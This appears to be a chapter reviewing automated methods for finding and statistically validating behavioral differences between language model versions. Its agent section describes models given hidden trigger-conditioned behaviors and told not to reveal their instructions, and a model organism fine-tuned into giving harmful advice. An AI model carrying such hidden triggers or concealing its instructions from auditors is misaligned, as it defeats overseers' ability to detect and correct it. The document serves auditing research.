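The researchers tested the system on 54 collections of texts that people had already sorted into two classes and described in words. They counted a success when one of the system's top five descriptions meant the same, or nearly the same, as a human one. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters succeeded on 7% of the collections by itself and on 31% with a verifier fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning the proposer as well raised this to 61%, and a larger fine-tuned GPT-3 reached 76%. The system described one collection more accurately than the accepted description did. Many researchers had used that collection to test whether models recognize subjective writing, but the system correctly identified its two classes as movie reviews and plot summaries.

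Texts also differ in ways that don't interest the auditor. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore told the proposer the purpose of the comparison, such as understanding the side effects of two drugs. They also used a different score, which they call validity:

$$\mathrm{validity}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[T(h,x)]$$

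$T(h,x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that hypothesis $h$ is true of text $x$, and $P$ and $Q$ are the old and new distributions. This is a difference in rates, measured with a judge, a language model used to decide whether a text fits a description. A single answer is enough to judge whether it contains a table, but judging whether an answer is "longer" requires a second answer to compare it with, so hypotheses of that kind need the earlier pairwise score.

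On synthetic texts with one relevant difference and a more obvious irrelevant one, GPT-4 found the relevant difference 27% of the time with both the goal and a verifier, 15% with only the verifier, and 8% with only the goal. On real texts, such as speeches and product reviews, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those of crowdworkers. However, in all five findings the paper describes in detail, the judge's scores showed a larger difference than the crowdworkers' did. For example, reviews of a low-cost airline mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of its parent company, by 38 percentage points according to the judge and 16 according to the crowdworkers. An auditor can use such scores to rank hypotheses, but they may overstate the size of a change.

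### VibeCheck

The first two systems compared texts of all kinds. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) adapted the scheme to pairs of language models. It compares two models' answers to the same prompt, so a difference in topic can't be mistaken for a difference between the models. It describes each difference as an axis with two ends, such as "formal" and "friendly", and calls the axis a vibe.

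GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, then decide which answer in each pair lies further toward one end of an axis. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its choice depends on the order, the pair counts as a tie. Each pair gets 1 or −1, or 0 for a tie, and the average over all pairs is the axis's separability score. The system drops axes with a score below 0.05 in absolute value and axes on which the two judges agree barely more than they would by chance.

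Next, a logistic regression uses the remaining axes to predict which model produced each answer. The proposer then receives the pairs that the regression got wrong and generates new axes that might explain them. Most of the experiments used three such rounds.

Dunlap and colleagues wanted to know why users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, liked Llama 3 70B about as much as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which did better on standard tests. Llama's answers had more humor, formatting and examples, and fewer comments on ethics, and users tended to vote for answers with these traits. VibeCheck's axes identified the model correctly for 69% of the pairs after one round and 80% after three. A fixed list of ten common axes reached 72%, so VibeCheck did better only after the extra rounds. Both sets predicted users' votes only about 60% of the time.

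These accuracies are not comparable with those of Sun and colleagues' classifiers, which had to identify a model from a single answer, a harder task than comparing two answers to the same prompt. On mathematics problems that both models solved, VibeCheck's axes distinguished GPT-4o from Llama 3 405B 97% of the time, largely because Llama divided its solutions into labeled steps.

To test VibeCheck, Dunlap and colleagues ran it on answers by people and by ChatGPT that 200 annotators had already compared. It found eight of the annotators' ten differences. One of the two it missed was that ChatGPT may invent facts. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that the proposer, itself a GPT model, is poor at noticing the weaknesses of GPT models. An auditor could reduce this risk by using a proposer from a different company than the model under test. VibeCheck can also produce different axes from one run to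 the next. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, criticize VibeCheck's lack of rigorous statistical validation and add a correction for false discoveries to their own system.

### From 1,000 pairs of answers to a list of hypotheses

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues describe a similar pipeline that uses more prompts and tests every hypothesis on new prompts. They take 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and get one answer per prompt from each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads each pair of answers and lists their differences, noting which model shows each trait more strongly.

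The same trait often comes up in different words, so the pipeline converts each note to an embedding and clusters similar notes. Before embedding the notes, it replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder. Otherwise, "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" might end up in different clusters. Gemini then summarizes each cluster as a single hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".

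To give the hypothesis a direction, the pipeline restores the model names and counts the notes about each model. If 70 of the 100 notes in a cluster are about model B, the hypothesis is that B shows the trait more. The pipeline discards a cluster if the leading model accounts for less than 65% of its notes. This filter is much stricter for large clusters than for small ones. If the two models did not differ and each note were equally likely to be about either, a cluster of 100 notes would pass about 0.4% of the time and a cluster of ten about a third of the time.

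A judge then checks the hypotheses on the original answers, and the pipeline drops those that the judge's decisions contradict. The share it keeps is the acceptance rate. Finally, the pipeline tests the remaining hypotheses on answers to 500 prompts that weren't used to generate them. For each prompt, the judge sees both answers in random order and chooses the one that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It doesn't know which model the hypothesis refers to.

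### Frequency and accuracy

Let $n$ be the number of test prompts, $n_+$ the number on which the judge picks the model named in the hypothesis, and $n_-$ the number on which it picks the other model. Kempf and colleagues define

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}$$

Frequency is how often the behavior shows up at all. Accuracy is how often the hypothesis points to the right model when it does. Earlier work had combined the two in a single score, which for this kind of judge is

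$$\frac{n_+-n_-}{n}=\text{frequency}\times(2\times\text{accuracy}-1)$$

VibeCheck's separability score has the same form. The table converts an example by Kempf and colleagues into counts for 500 prompts, with invented hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Named model | Other model | Neither | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous advice | 50 | 0 | 450 | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
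| Has a warmer tone | 275 | 225 | 0 | 100% | 55% | 0.10 |

Both hypotheses score 0.10, but they describe very different changes. Dangerous advice is rare but always comes from the named model. The difference in tone is present in every pair but so slight that the other model often seems warmer. The evidence also differs in strength. A judge choosing between the models at random would have less than a one in a quadrillion chance of getting all 50 right, but about a 1.4% chance of getting at least 275 out of 500 right.

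Three language models also rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for how interesting and how abstract it was. "Uses more vertical bars" is at the bottom of the abstraction scale, and a claim about how a model handles uncertainty is near the top. These ratings are subjective and are mainly useful for comparing one method's output with another's.

### A separate reader model

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) find candidate differences by feeding the answers from both sides to a third model, the reader, and examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. The reader is Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The auditor therefore needs only text from the audited model, not access to its internals.

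The raw activations mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained separately, converts them into a longer list of features and back again:

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the reader's activation on one token, $a$ contains the feature strengths, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that $\hat x$ is close to $x$ while as few features as possible are active. Because only a few can be active at a time, many features each respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs or text stuck in a repetitive loop. Jiang and colleagues used an autoencoder with 65,536 features.

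A feature counts as present in an answer if it fires on at least one token. For each feature, the method computes the share of each side's answers that contain it and subtracts one share from the other. It keeps the features with the largest differences, up to 200. A language model labels each of these features by comparing passages where it fires with passages where it doesn't. The model then condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses for a judge to check.

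Jiang and colleagues found that each generation of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 discussed trade-offs more often than the last, and that offers of personalized follow-up help began with GPT-4.1. The method also found behavior that few auditors would have thought to count. LLaVA-Next, which developers made by training the chat model Vicuna to handle images, sometimes inserted words like "nobody" or "everybody" where they made no sense.

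The reader method uses fewer tokens than having a language model compare every pair of answers, but how many fewer depends on the task. It used about an eighth as many to find what set one model apart from nine others, because it could reuse each model's features in every comparison. With only two sets of answers, it used roughly half as many. In those cases, its hypotheses covered the differences about as well as the language model's, or slightly worse.

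### A model that gives risky advice

Kempf and colleagues compared their pipeline with a modified version of the reader method on the same answers. They showed the reader the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the prompt was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" They also asked for 40 hypotheses instead of ten.

The first test used a model organism, a model deliberately altered to show a known behavior. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The test compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model altered in this way with the original. The table shows some of the hypotheses about the altered model, with the combined score calculated from the two published figures.

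| Hypothesis about the altered model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Invents facts and details | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Gives potentially harmful advice that is simplified or overconfident | Reader | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
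| Promotes aggressive or rapid growth strategies | Reader | 82.4% | 3.4% | 0.02 |

Both methods found the harmful advice, but both missed that another altered model had been trained to assume its users were women. The harmful advice appeared on only 17 of the 500 test prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), but the judge attributed it to the altered model all 17 times. Ranking the hypotheses by combined score would put the change in length far ahead of the harmful advice. VibeCheck's cutoff of 0.05 would have removed a difference with these figures.

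The frequencies also depend on how a hypothesis is worded. The reader method's version of the harmful-advice hypothesis is broader and applied to five times as many prompts, so neither figure by itself is the rate of harmful advice.

Only the language-model pipeline detected that the answers had become shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. The features describe a passage's content, and apparently none of those selected represented the length of the whole answer. A change this large can also distort the feature counts, because a long answer gives every feature more chances to fire. A feature that fired at random on one token in a thousand would appear in about 7% of 68-token answers and 39% of 496-token answers. An auditor should compare answer lengths, which takes one line of code and no language model, before using the reader method.

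The language-model pipeline was also the only method to find the invented facts. Only the reader method found the talk of aggressive growth, which is closer to the financial subject of the training data. Some of the reader method's other hypotheses were harder to use. One was that the altered model used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions.

### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

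The second comparison is closer to an auditor's usual task. Kempf and colleagues compared a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview dated September 2025, looking for differences that Google had not documented. Both methods showed that the preview structured its answers more, with headings and tables. The language-model pipeline described the stable version's style as continuous and narrative.

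The language-model pipeline produced the hypothesis that the preview uses tables "to present organized and structured information". The reader method identified the characters that make up a table in plain text, the vertical bar and the hyphen. The three raters gave the pipeline's description an abstraction score of 3.0 and the reader method's 1.33. The reader method also found that the preview used more mathematical notation. The pipeline's hypotheses covered this only indirectly, by describing the stable version's lack of advanced formatting.

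Formatting is easy to count, so the researchers could confirm both findings directly. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%, respectively. The judge had found a difference in table use on 11.4% of the test prompts, close to the 13-point gap in the direct count. When a hypothesis describes something a simple program can count, an auditor should count it, because the result doesn't depend on a judge.

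The hypotheses here had an average accuracy of 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the reader method, compared with more than 87% for both methods on the deliberately altered models. Fine-tuning on risky advice had changed Qwen drastically, whereas two versions of a commercial model may differ only slightly in most answers. Results on deliberately altered models may therefore overstate how well these methods work on a routine update.

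Kempf and colleagues also tried a grey-box method. They had one model write an answer, used both models' token probabilities to find the points where they disagreed most, and had each model continue from those points 20 times. When asked to write an anniversary message, the preview began the next part with a heading mark all 20 times, while the stable version used bold type. Nearly all the differences were of this kind. The method can locate the exact token where two versions diverge, but it did not reveal any broader change in behavior.

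### Token patterns for people to interpret

*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Spotlight, a method that finds differences in wording and leaves a person to describe them. Spotlight searches two sets of answers for token patterns, which are groups of words that occur together in the same answer much more often in one set than in the other. The pattern {Dear, Professor}, for example, might indicate that one set of emails is more formal. The search is based on data compression, so it keeps a pattern if the pattern lets a program store the two sets in less space. This helps to exclude chance differences and repetitions of the same finding.

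Hedderich and colleagues asked Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 for short stories about a doctor named Li. Spotlight returned the pattern {She, she} for the newer model, and reading the stories confirmed that the share with a female doctor had risen from 56% to 79%. When the researchers replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o-mini, more than 60% of the doctor stories suddenly mentioned oatmeal for breakfast. Most stories about a farmer in Kenya had a main character named Juma, whereas the older model had used a variety of names. The loss of variety was visible only across many stories, because any one of them would have looked normal.

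Spotlight needs enough text to separate a pattern from chance. In a test with known answers, 50% of the doctors were men in one set of stories and 80% in the other. Spotlight missed the difference with ten stories per set and found it with 50. With larger sets, it found the difference when the second share was 70%, but not when it was 60%. It also finds only differences that show up in particular words, so it could miss that a model reasons less carefully if the vocabulary stays the same.

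Hedderich and colleagues tested whether the patterns help by asking 50 people to compare two groups of ten very short texts. Without a pattern, fewer than 60% noticed that the doctors' gender differed, and only 25% noticed that farmers grew corn in one group and beans and maize in the other. Showing participants the relevant pattern raised both figures, especially the second. In the farming task, 54% of participants reported differences other than the crops, although only the crops differed systematically.

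## How can a true description be told from a false one?

A language model asked how two sets of answers differ will usually name some differences, even if both sets came from the same version. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models search for patterns in the behavior of a single model, such as dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. Five of the search methods had no statistical test and relied on the searching model's own judgment. The researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the reported patterns were false, depending on the method. The study did not compare two versions, but a model proposing differences between versions can make the same kind of error.

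A false hypothesis can also pass a check by chance. An auditor who tests 100 false hypotheses at the 5% level should expect about five to pass. The check usually relies on a judge too, and judges make mistakes.

### New prompts and a blinded judge

Suppose a model reads 20 pairs of answers from two identical versions and might notice any of 200 traits. In each pair, either answer is equally likely to show a given trait more strongly. A trait has about a 2% chance of being stronger in the "new" version's answer in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, so around four of the 200 traits will do so by chance. The model is most likely to report these traits, and checking them on the same 20 pairs would confirm them all. On new prompts, each would be stronger in the "new" version's answer only about half the time.

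The auditor should divide the prompts into two parts before anyone reads the answers, using one to generate hypotheses and the other to test them. All the answers to a prompt belong in the same part, as with a trained classifier. If the auditor rewrites a failed hypothesis after reading the test answers, the new version must be tested on new prompts.

The judge should not know which version wrote an answer, because labels affect its scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognize. On a seven-point scale, selections averaged 4.9 when labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 when attributed to "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the first label, and the selection's true source hardly affected the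 scores. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false model names could reverse a ranking and change how often judges preferred a text by up to 50 percentage points.

Even a file name can change how a model rates a document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents. Each document appeared under six file names, such as "Document_from_Claude", and each model rated every combination 152 times. On average, the file names shifted scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10. But for one document, the file name moved Sonnet's average by 0.85 points, or 44% of the gap between its highest- and lowest-rated documents. The direction of the effect also varied between documents, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.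 It is safer to remove every model name, date and version number, including any in the answers.

### Correcting for many hypotheses

A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis. That is stricter than necessary for a list of descriptions, where an auditor may tolerate a few errors if most of the list is true. The false discovery rate measures this:

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

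$R$ is the number of hypotheses the auditor accepts, and $V$ is the number of those that are false. If the auditor accepts none, the fraction $V/R$ counts as zero.

The usual way to control this rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with the limit $(i/m)\,q$, where $q$ is the target rate. They find the highest rank at which the p-value is within its limit, then accept that hypothesis and every one ranked before it. The table shows five hypotheses with a target of 5%.

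| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The first three pass. Without a correction, the fourth would also pass. Bonferroni would apply the limit of 0.01 to all five and keep only the first. $m$ has to include every hypothesis the auditor tested, including those not worth reporting.

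The procedure's guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence between the tests, and hypotheses about the same answers often overlap. A version based on e-values keeps the guarantee under any dependence. With five hypotheses and a 5% target, a hypothesis can pass only if at least one e-value is 100 or more, or two are 50 or more, or three are 33.3 or more, and so on. Converting the p-values in the table with the formula $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ gives 15.8, 4.6, 3.5, 2.4 and 0.9, so none would pass.

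Madras and colleagues added a more powerful form of this test to the five search methods, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. They used half of the queries for the search and half to test its results. The false discovery rate fell to around the target, although it was higher on some tasks. With the same total number of queries, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. For most auditors this is worthwhile, since the original lists were often mostly false. They also developed DISCO, a method that found more true patterns at the same target, partly because it does not require auditors to fix the number of hypotheses in advance.

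### From 20 pairs of answers to a confirmed hypothesis

Pope and colleagues combine separate prompts, a blinded judge and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure in a pipeline that compares a model with an altered copy. Their prompts come from three public collections. Persona contains statements that express 135 traits and opinions, TruthfulQA has 817 questions about common misconceptions, and BOLD has the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. They keep Persona's 135 categories and sort BOLD into 50 groups of similar prompts and TruthfulQA into 15.

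For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis of up to about 100 words. A cheaper judge, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads the hypothesis along with one answer to a new prompt from the same group, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer matches the description of the first model rather than the second. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two models' scores, checks whether the first model's answers tend to score higher. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for the number of hypotheses in each collection, with a target false discovery rate of 5%.

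The researchers collect between 80 and 400 scores per hypothesis. They measure each hypothesis's strength by AUC, the probability that an answer from the first model scores higher than one from the second. At the strictest significance threshold for 135 hypotheses, the AUC must reach about 0.72 with 80 scores or about 0.60 with 400. Generating and testing a hypothesis costs about $0.09 on average, so the 200 hypotheses for all three collections cost around $18.

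To test whether the pipeline could find a known change, Pope and colleagues gave one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a narcissist or someone interested in music. They tested 36 personas four times each and counted only hypotheses from the 35 groups of prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one confirmed hypothesis described the hidden persona, and on average 65% of the groups produced such a hypothesis. The share was lowest, at 10%, for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed even when instructed to.

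Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether a hypothesis matched the persona. On a sample of 60, it agreed with one researcher 83% of the time and with another 77% of the time. The two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time.

The personas changed the answers so much that an average of 34.6 out of 35 hypotheses passed. About a third of the confirmed hypotheses therefore did not describe the hidden persona. Most of these named related but less specific traits.

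### Three real alterations

The researchers then applied the pipeline to three models altered by other training or editing methods. The first was a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on reasoning written by the model DeepSeek-R1. The second was Llama 3 8B with ten facts edited directly in its weights. The third was a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter, a process called unlearning. The table gives the average number of confirmed hypotheses over three runs.

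| Alteration | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model trained on reasoning kept to the subject better and more often described itself as an AI without personal goals. The model with edited facts drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question about where someone lived. This model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to the Persona statements had barely changed, so a conventional test would have missed the drift.

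The unlearned model differed mainly when completing Wikipedia sentences, where it more often left blanks, wrote something vague or got facts wrong. None of the hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter. An auditor using only Persona would have confirmed nothing and might have concluded that the unlearning had no side effects.

Pope and colleagues take the zero result on Persona as a sign that the pipeline does not report false differences. The result is encouraging, because about seven of 135 false hypotheses would pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level. But the two models were not identical, and the paper reports no A/A comparison, in which a model is compared with itself. That would test every step of the pipeline at once. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* includes this check for a system that both proposes and validates differences. The rate of false findings was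 low but not zero, and the team expects that separating proposal from validation would reduce it substantially.

The TruthfulQA results are less certain than they look. The dataset has too few questions for the test, so each model answered every question 20 to 100 times. The researchers prevented leakage by keeping all the answers to a question on the same side of the split. However, the Mann-Whitney test still treats every score as an independent observation. A group has about 54 questions on average, and only some are available for testing, so the 120 to 400 scores per hypothesis come from at most a few dozen questions.

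Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent should cause few false alarms, because both models answered the same questions. But as with other clustered samples, it exaggerates the evidence that a hypothesis holds for questions outside the collection. Averaging the scores for each question first would avoid this problem, which does not arise on Persona because each model answered each prompt only once.

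### What confirmation proves

A confirmed hypothesis helps the judge tell the two versions apart on new prompts, but Pope and colleagues state that some of its clauses may still be inaccurate. Their test also favors long sentences that combine several differences, because each difference gives the judge another clue.

One such hypothesis concerned answers to narcissistic statements. According to it, the model trained on reasoning worked step by step, defined terms, brought up the "Chinese Dream" and sometimes left a stray marker from its reasoning in the text, while the original model inserted song quotes and an unrelated case study. This hypothesis had an AUC of 0.90. A shortened version that kept the step-by-step analysis and the original model's tangents but left out the marker and other details had an AUC of 0.75, so the omitted details evidently helped the judge a lot. The full hypothesis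 would probably still have passed if the clause about the Chinese Dream had been false.

The judge used by Kempf and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it is instructed to prefer the answer that meets more of the criteria in a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is "uses more tables and gives more dangerous advice" and only the use of tables has changed, answers with tables meet one more criterion and the whole hypothesis can pass. The auditor should split such a hypothesis into separate claims, test each one on new prompts, and count them all in the correction for multiple tests. For each claim that passes, the auditor can report the frequency and accuracy.

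Summaries of the findings also need to be tested. At the end of Pope and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5 condenses the confirmed hypotheses into themes, such as the edited model being more willing to justify harm or deception. These themes are the easiest part of the output to read, but the pipeline does not test them. Pope and colleagues suggest testing them in future work.

The number of confirmed hypotheses also does not measure the size of a change. The pipeline prompts GPT-5 to avoid themes that earlier hypotheses have covered. In one comparison on Persona, removing this instruction doubled the number of confirmed hypotheses about the edited model from 9 to 18, even though the two models were the same.

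### Errors that blinding does not remove

Pope and colleagues repeated their three comparisons with other judges. The table shows the average number of confirmed hypotheses per prompt collection.

| Judge | Training on reasoning | Editing ten facts | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.7 | 29.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.3 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 44.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

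All three judges detected the large change, but two of them missed nearly all the side effects of unlearning. The hypotheses about those side effects could still be true. If a blinded judge makes random mistakes, the test loses power but does not produce more false alarms, so it may fail to confirm a subtle difference because of the judge's errors, even when the models do differ.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers appeared in the opposite order, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B changed 32%. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise, but it does not help with a preference for longer answers, which the study also found in both models. If a new version writes more, a judge may credit it with other qualities, such as thoroughness. The auditor can check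 for this by repeating the test on pairs of answers that are similar in length.

Removing labels seems to solve only part of the problem, because a judge may also favor a familiar style. In a second experiment, Popov had models from the same three companies write 90 texts. Even when the file name gave no hint of the author, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than their general quality and its usual strictness would predict. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference in blind scoring after similar adjustments, once they excluded two judges that gave most selections one of two adjacent scores. But their judges saw only selections from a fixed list, not model-written text.

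Averaging the scores of several models, as Popov suggests, works only if their errors differ. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority votes helped little because judges tended to make the same mistakes. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent.

The effect of a judge's errors on a measured rate follows from its sensitivity $q_1$, the share of answers with the behavior that it recognizes, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of answers without the behavior that it correctly rejects. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

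$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that recognizes 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If dangerous advice rises from 10% to 18% of answers, the share this judge flags rises from 36% to 40.8%. Both flagged shares are far too high, and the measured increase is 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.

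Now suppose the true rate stays at 10%, but the new version writes more bluntly and the judge wrongly flags 40% of its harmless answers instead of 30%. The reported rate rises from 36% to 45%. The new version is blunter, but the hypothesis that the true rate rose is false. Testing on new prompts, hiding the version names and correcting for many hypotheses would not expose the mistake, and a larger sample would only make the p-value smaller.

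An auditor can correct the rate if people label some of the answers:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+\hat q_0-1}{\hat q_0+\hat q_1-1}$$

The hats mark estimates. In the example, the auditor would have to estimate the judge's specificity separately for each version, because it fell from 70% to 60%. With 100 harmless answers from each version, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to detect a 10-point gap reliably. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when there are few labeled answers, and that correction does not fully make up for a poor judge.

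Kempf and colleagues consider it essential for people to check important hypotheses by hand. To check a claim about dangerous advice, a person could read a random sample of the answers that the judge flagged from each version, mixed together and without version names. If most of these answers are blunt but harmless, the auditor should reword the hypothesis and test it again on new prompts.

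## Does an agent that writes its own prompts find more?

The methods for describing differences in words have so far relied on prompts the auditor chose in advance. Kempf and colleagues, for example, took 1,000 from real chatbot conversations. A collection like this covers common requests, but if a difference appears on only one request in 10,000, 1,000 random requests have about a 90% chance of missing it. An agent, a language model that works in a loop and uses tools, can search for such cases. It sends a prompt to both versions, reads the answers, and writes further prompts to test any difference it suspects.

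### An agent with ten turns

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a very simple agent of this kind. It has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each of two models. The models keep no memory of earlier prompts, and the agent sees only their final answers, not their reasoning. The team instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and warned it about small samples and confirmation bias. When the agent finds a possible difference, it tries other prompts and looks for cases where its prediction fails. At the end, it reports either a difference and the condition under which it occurs, or that it found none.

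The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different opening prompt each time, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday or for a Python function that reverses a string. Each set of 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings, from which Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting.

When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names and wrote about both men and women. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the prompt mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash could write a text of exactly 41 characters on request, which Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to do.

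These findings are more specific than most from fixed prompt sets, such as Kempf and colleagues' finding that another Gemini model used more tables. Few people ask a chatbot for exactly 41 characters, so a random sample of conversations would probably not have revealed that difference. But the agent's findings don't show how often users encounter a difference, because the agent writes prompts to bring it out. Measuring that requires a prompt set drawn from real use. The team reports that the findings held up in spot checks, which are weaker evidence than a test with a planned sample.

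### Planted behaviors

To test the agent on known differences, the team planted behaviors in one of two otherwise identical models. The altered model replied in French, avoided the letter "e" or wrote in British English, but only when the prompt met a condition called the trigger. A separate language model checked each prompt, and the altered model received the hidden instruction only if the trigger was present. Without this step, the instruction might have subtly changed the model's answers to every prompt. The team also told the model not to reveal its instructions, so that the agent couldn't just ask for them.

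| Trigger | Opening prompts that meet it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The prompt is in English | 50 |
| It has fewer than 30 words | 50 |
| It gives a direct command | 34 |
| It contains a number | 22 |
| It puts some text in quotation marks | 6 |
| It mentions an animal | 4 |
| It contains spelling errors | 0 |

A language model scored each finding from 0 to 1, giving half a point for identifying the trigger and half a point for identifying the behavior. It gave a quarter point for a narrower version of either, such as when the agent named cats but the trigger was any animal.

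One finding that received full marks was about the model that replied in French to prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that the model switched to English when prompts reached between 175 and 180 characters, about 30 words. It could locate the boundary this precisely only by trying prompts of different lengths. A fixed prompt set would have needed many prompts close to that length to do the same.

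The agent was generally much better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. The team cautions that this may only reflect its choice of triggers and behaviors. Still, triggers are probably harder to find, because a single French answer to an English question shows the behavior, but the agent has to compare prompts that differ in one respect to find the trigger. For instance, all 50 opening prompts were in English, so the agent would not learn that the prompt's language mattered until it tried another language.

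Customers need to know what triggers a change to work out which of their requests it affects. An auditor should therefore check that the difference appears on new prompts that meet the reported condition and disappears on prompts that don't. Pope and colleagues did something similar when they tested each hypothesis on other groups of prompts as well as the group that suggested it. For the model with ten edited facts, the average AUC on the Persona prompts fell from 0.63 in the original group to 0.57 in the others, so the hypotheses were partly specific to their subjects.

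A finding that scores zero can still be true. In one run, the planted behavior was British English triggered by spelling errors, but the agent reported that only one of the models acknowledged the name Gemini when asked. This difference may have been a real side effect of the hidden instructions. The agent also missed the main planted behavior in a fine-tuned model while reporting other differences that seemed real.

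### Questioning two models instead of one

Language models already audit single models for odd behavior, so the team tested whether having a second model to compare with helped. It gave a nearly identical agent access to only the altered model. This agent also often noticed replies in French, so the team used subtler changes, such as making answers about 10% longer or indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four. The agent with two models almost always scored higher.

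One example suggests why. The team altered a model so that it switched from its usual Python indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models noticed the different indentation but missed the trigger. The agent with one model reported that all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were named Barnaby. That may well have been true, but it was probably true of the unaltered model too. Two-space indentation doesn't look odd to an agent that doesn't know what the other version does.

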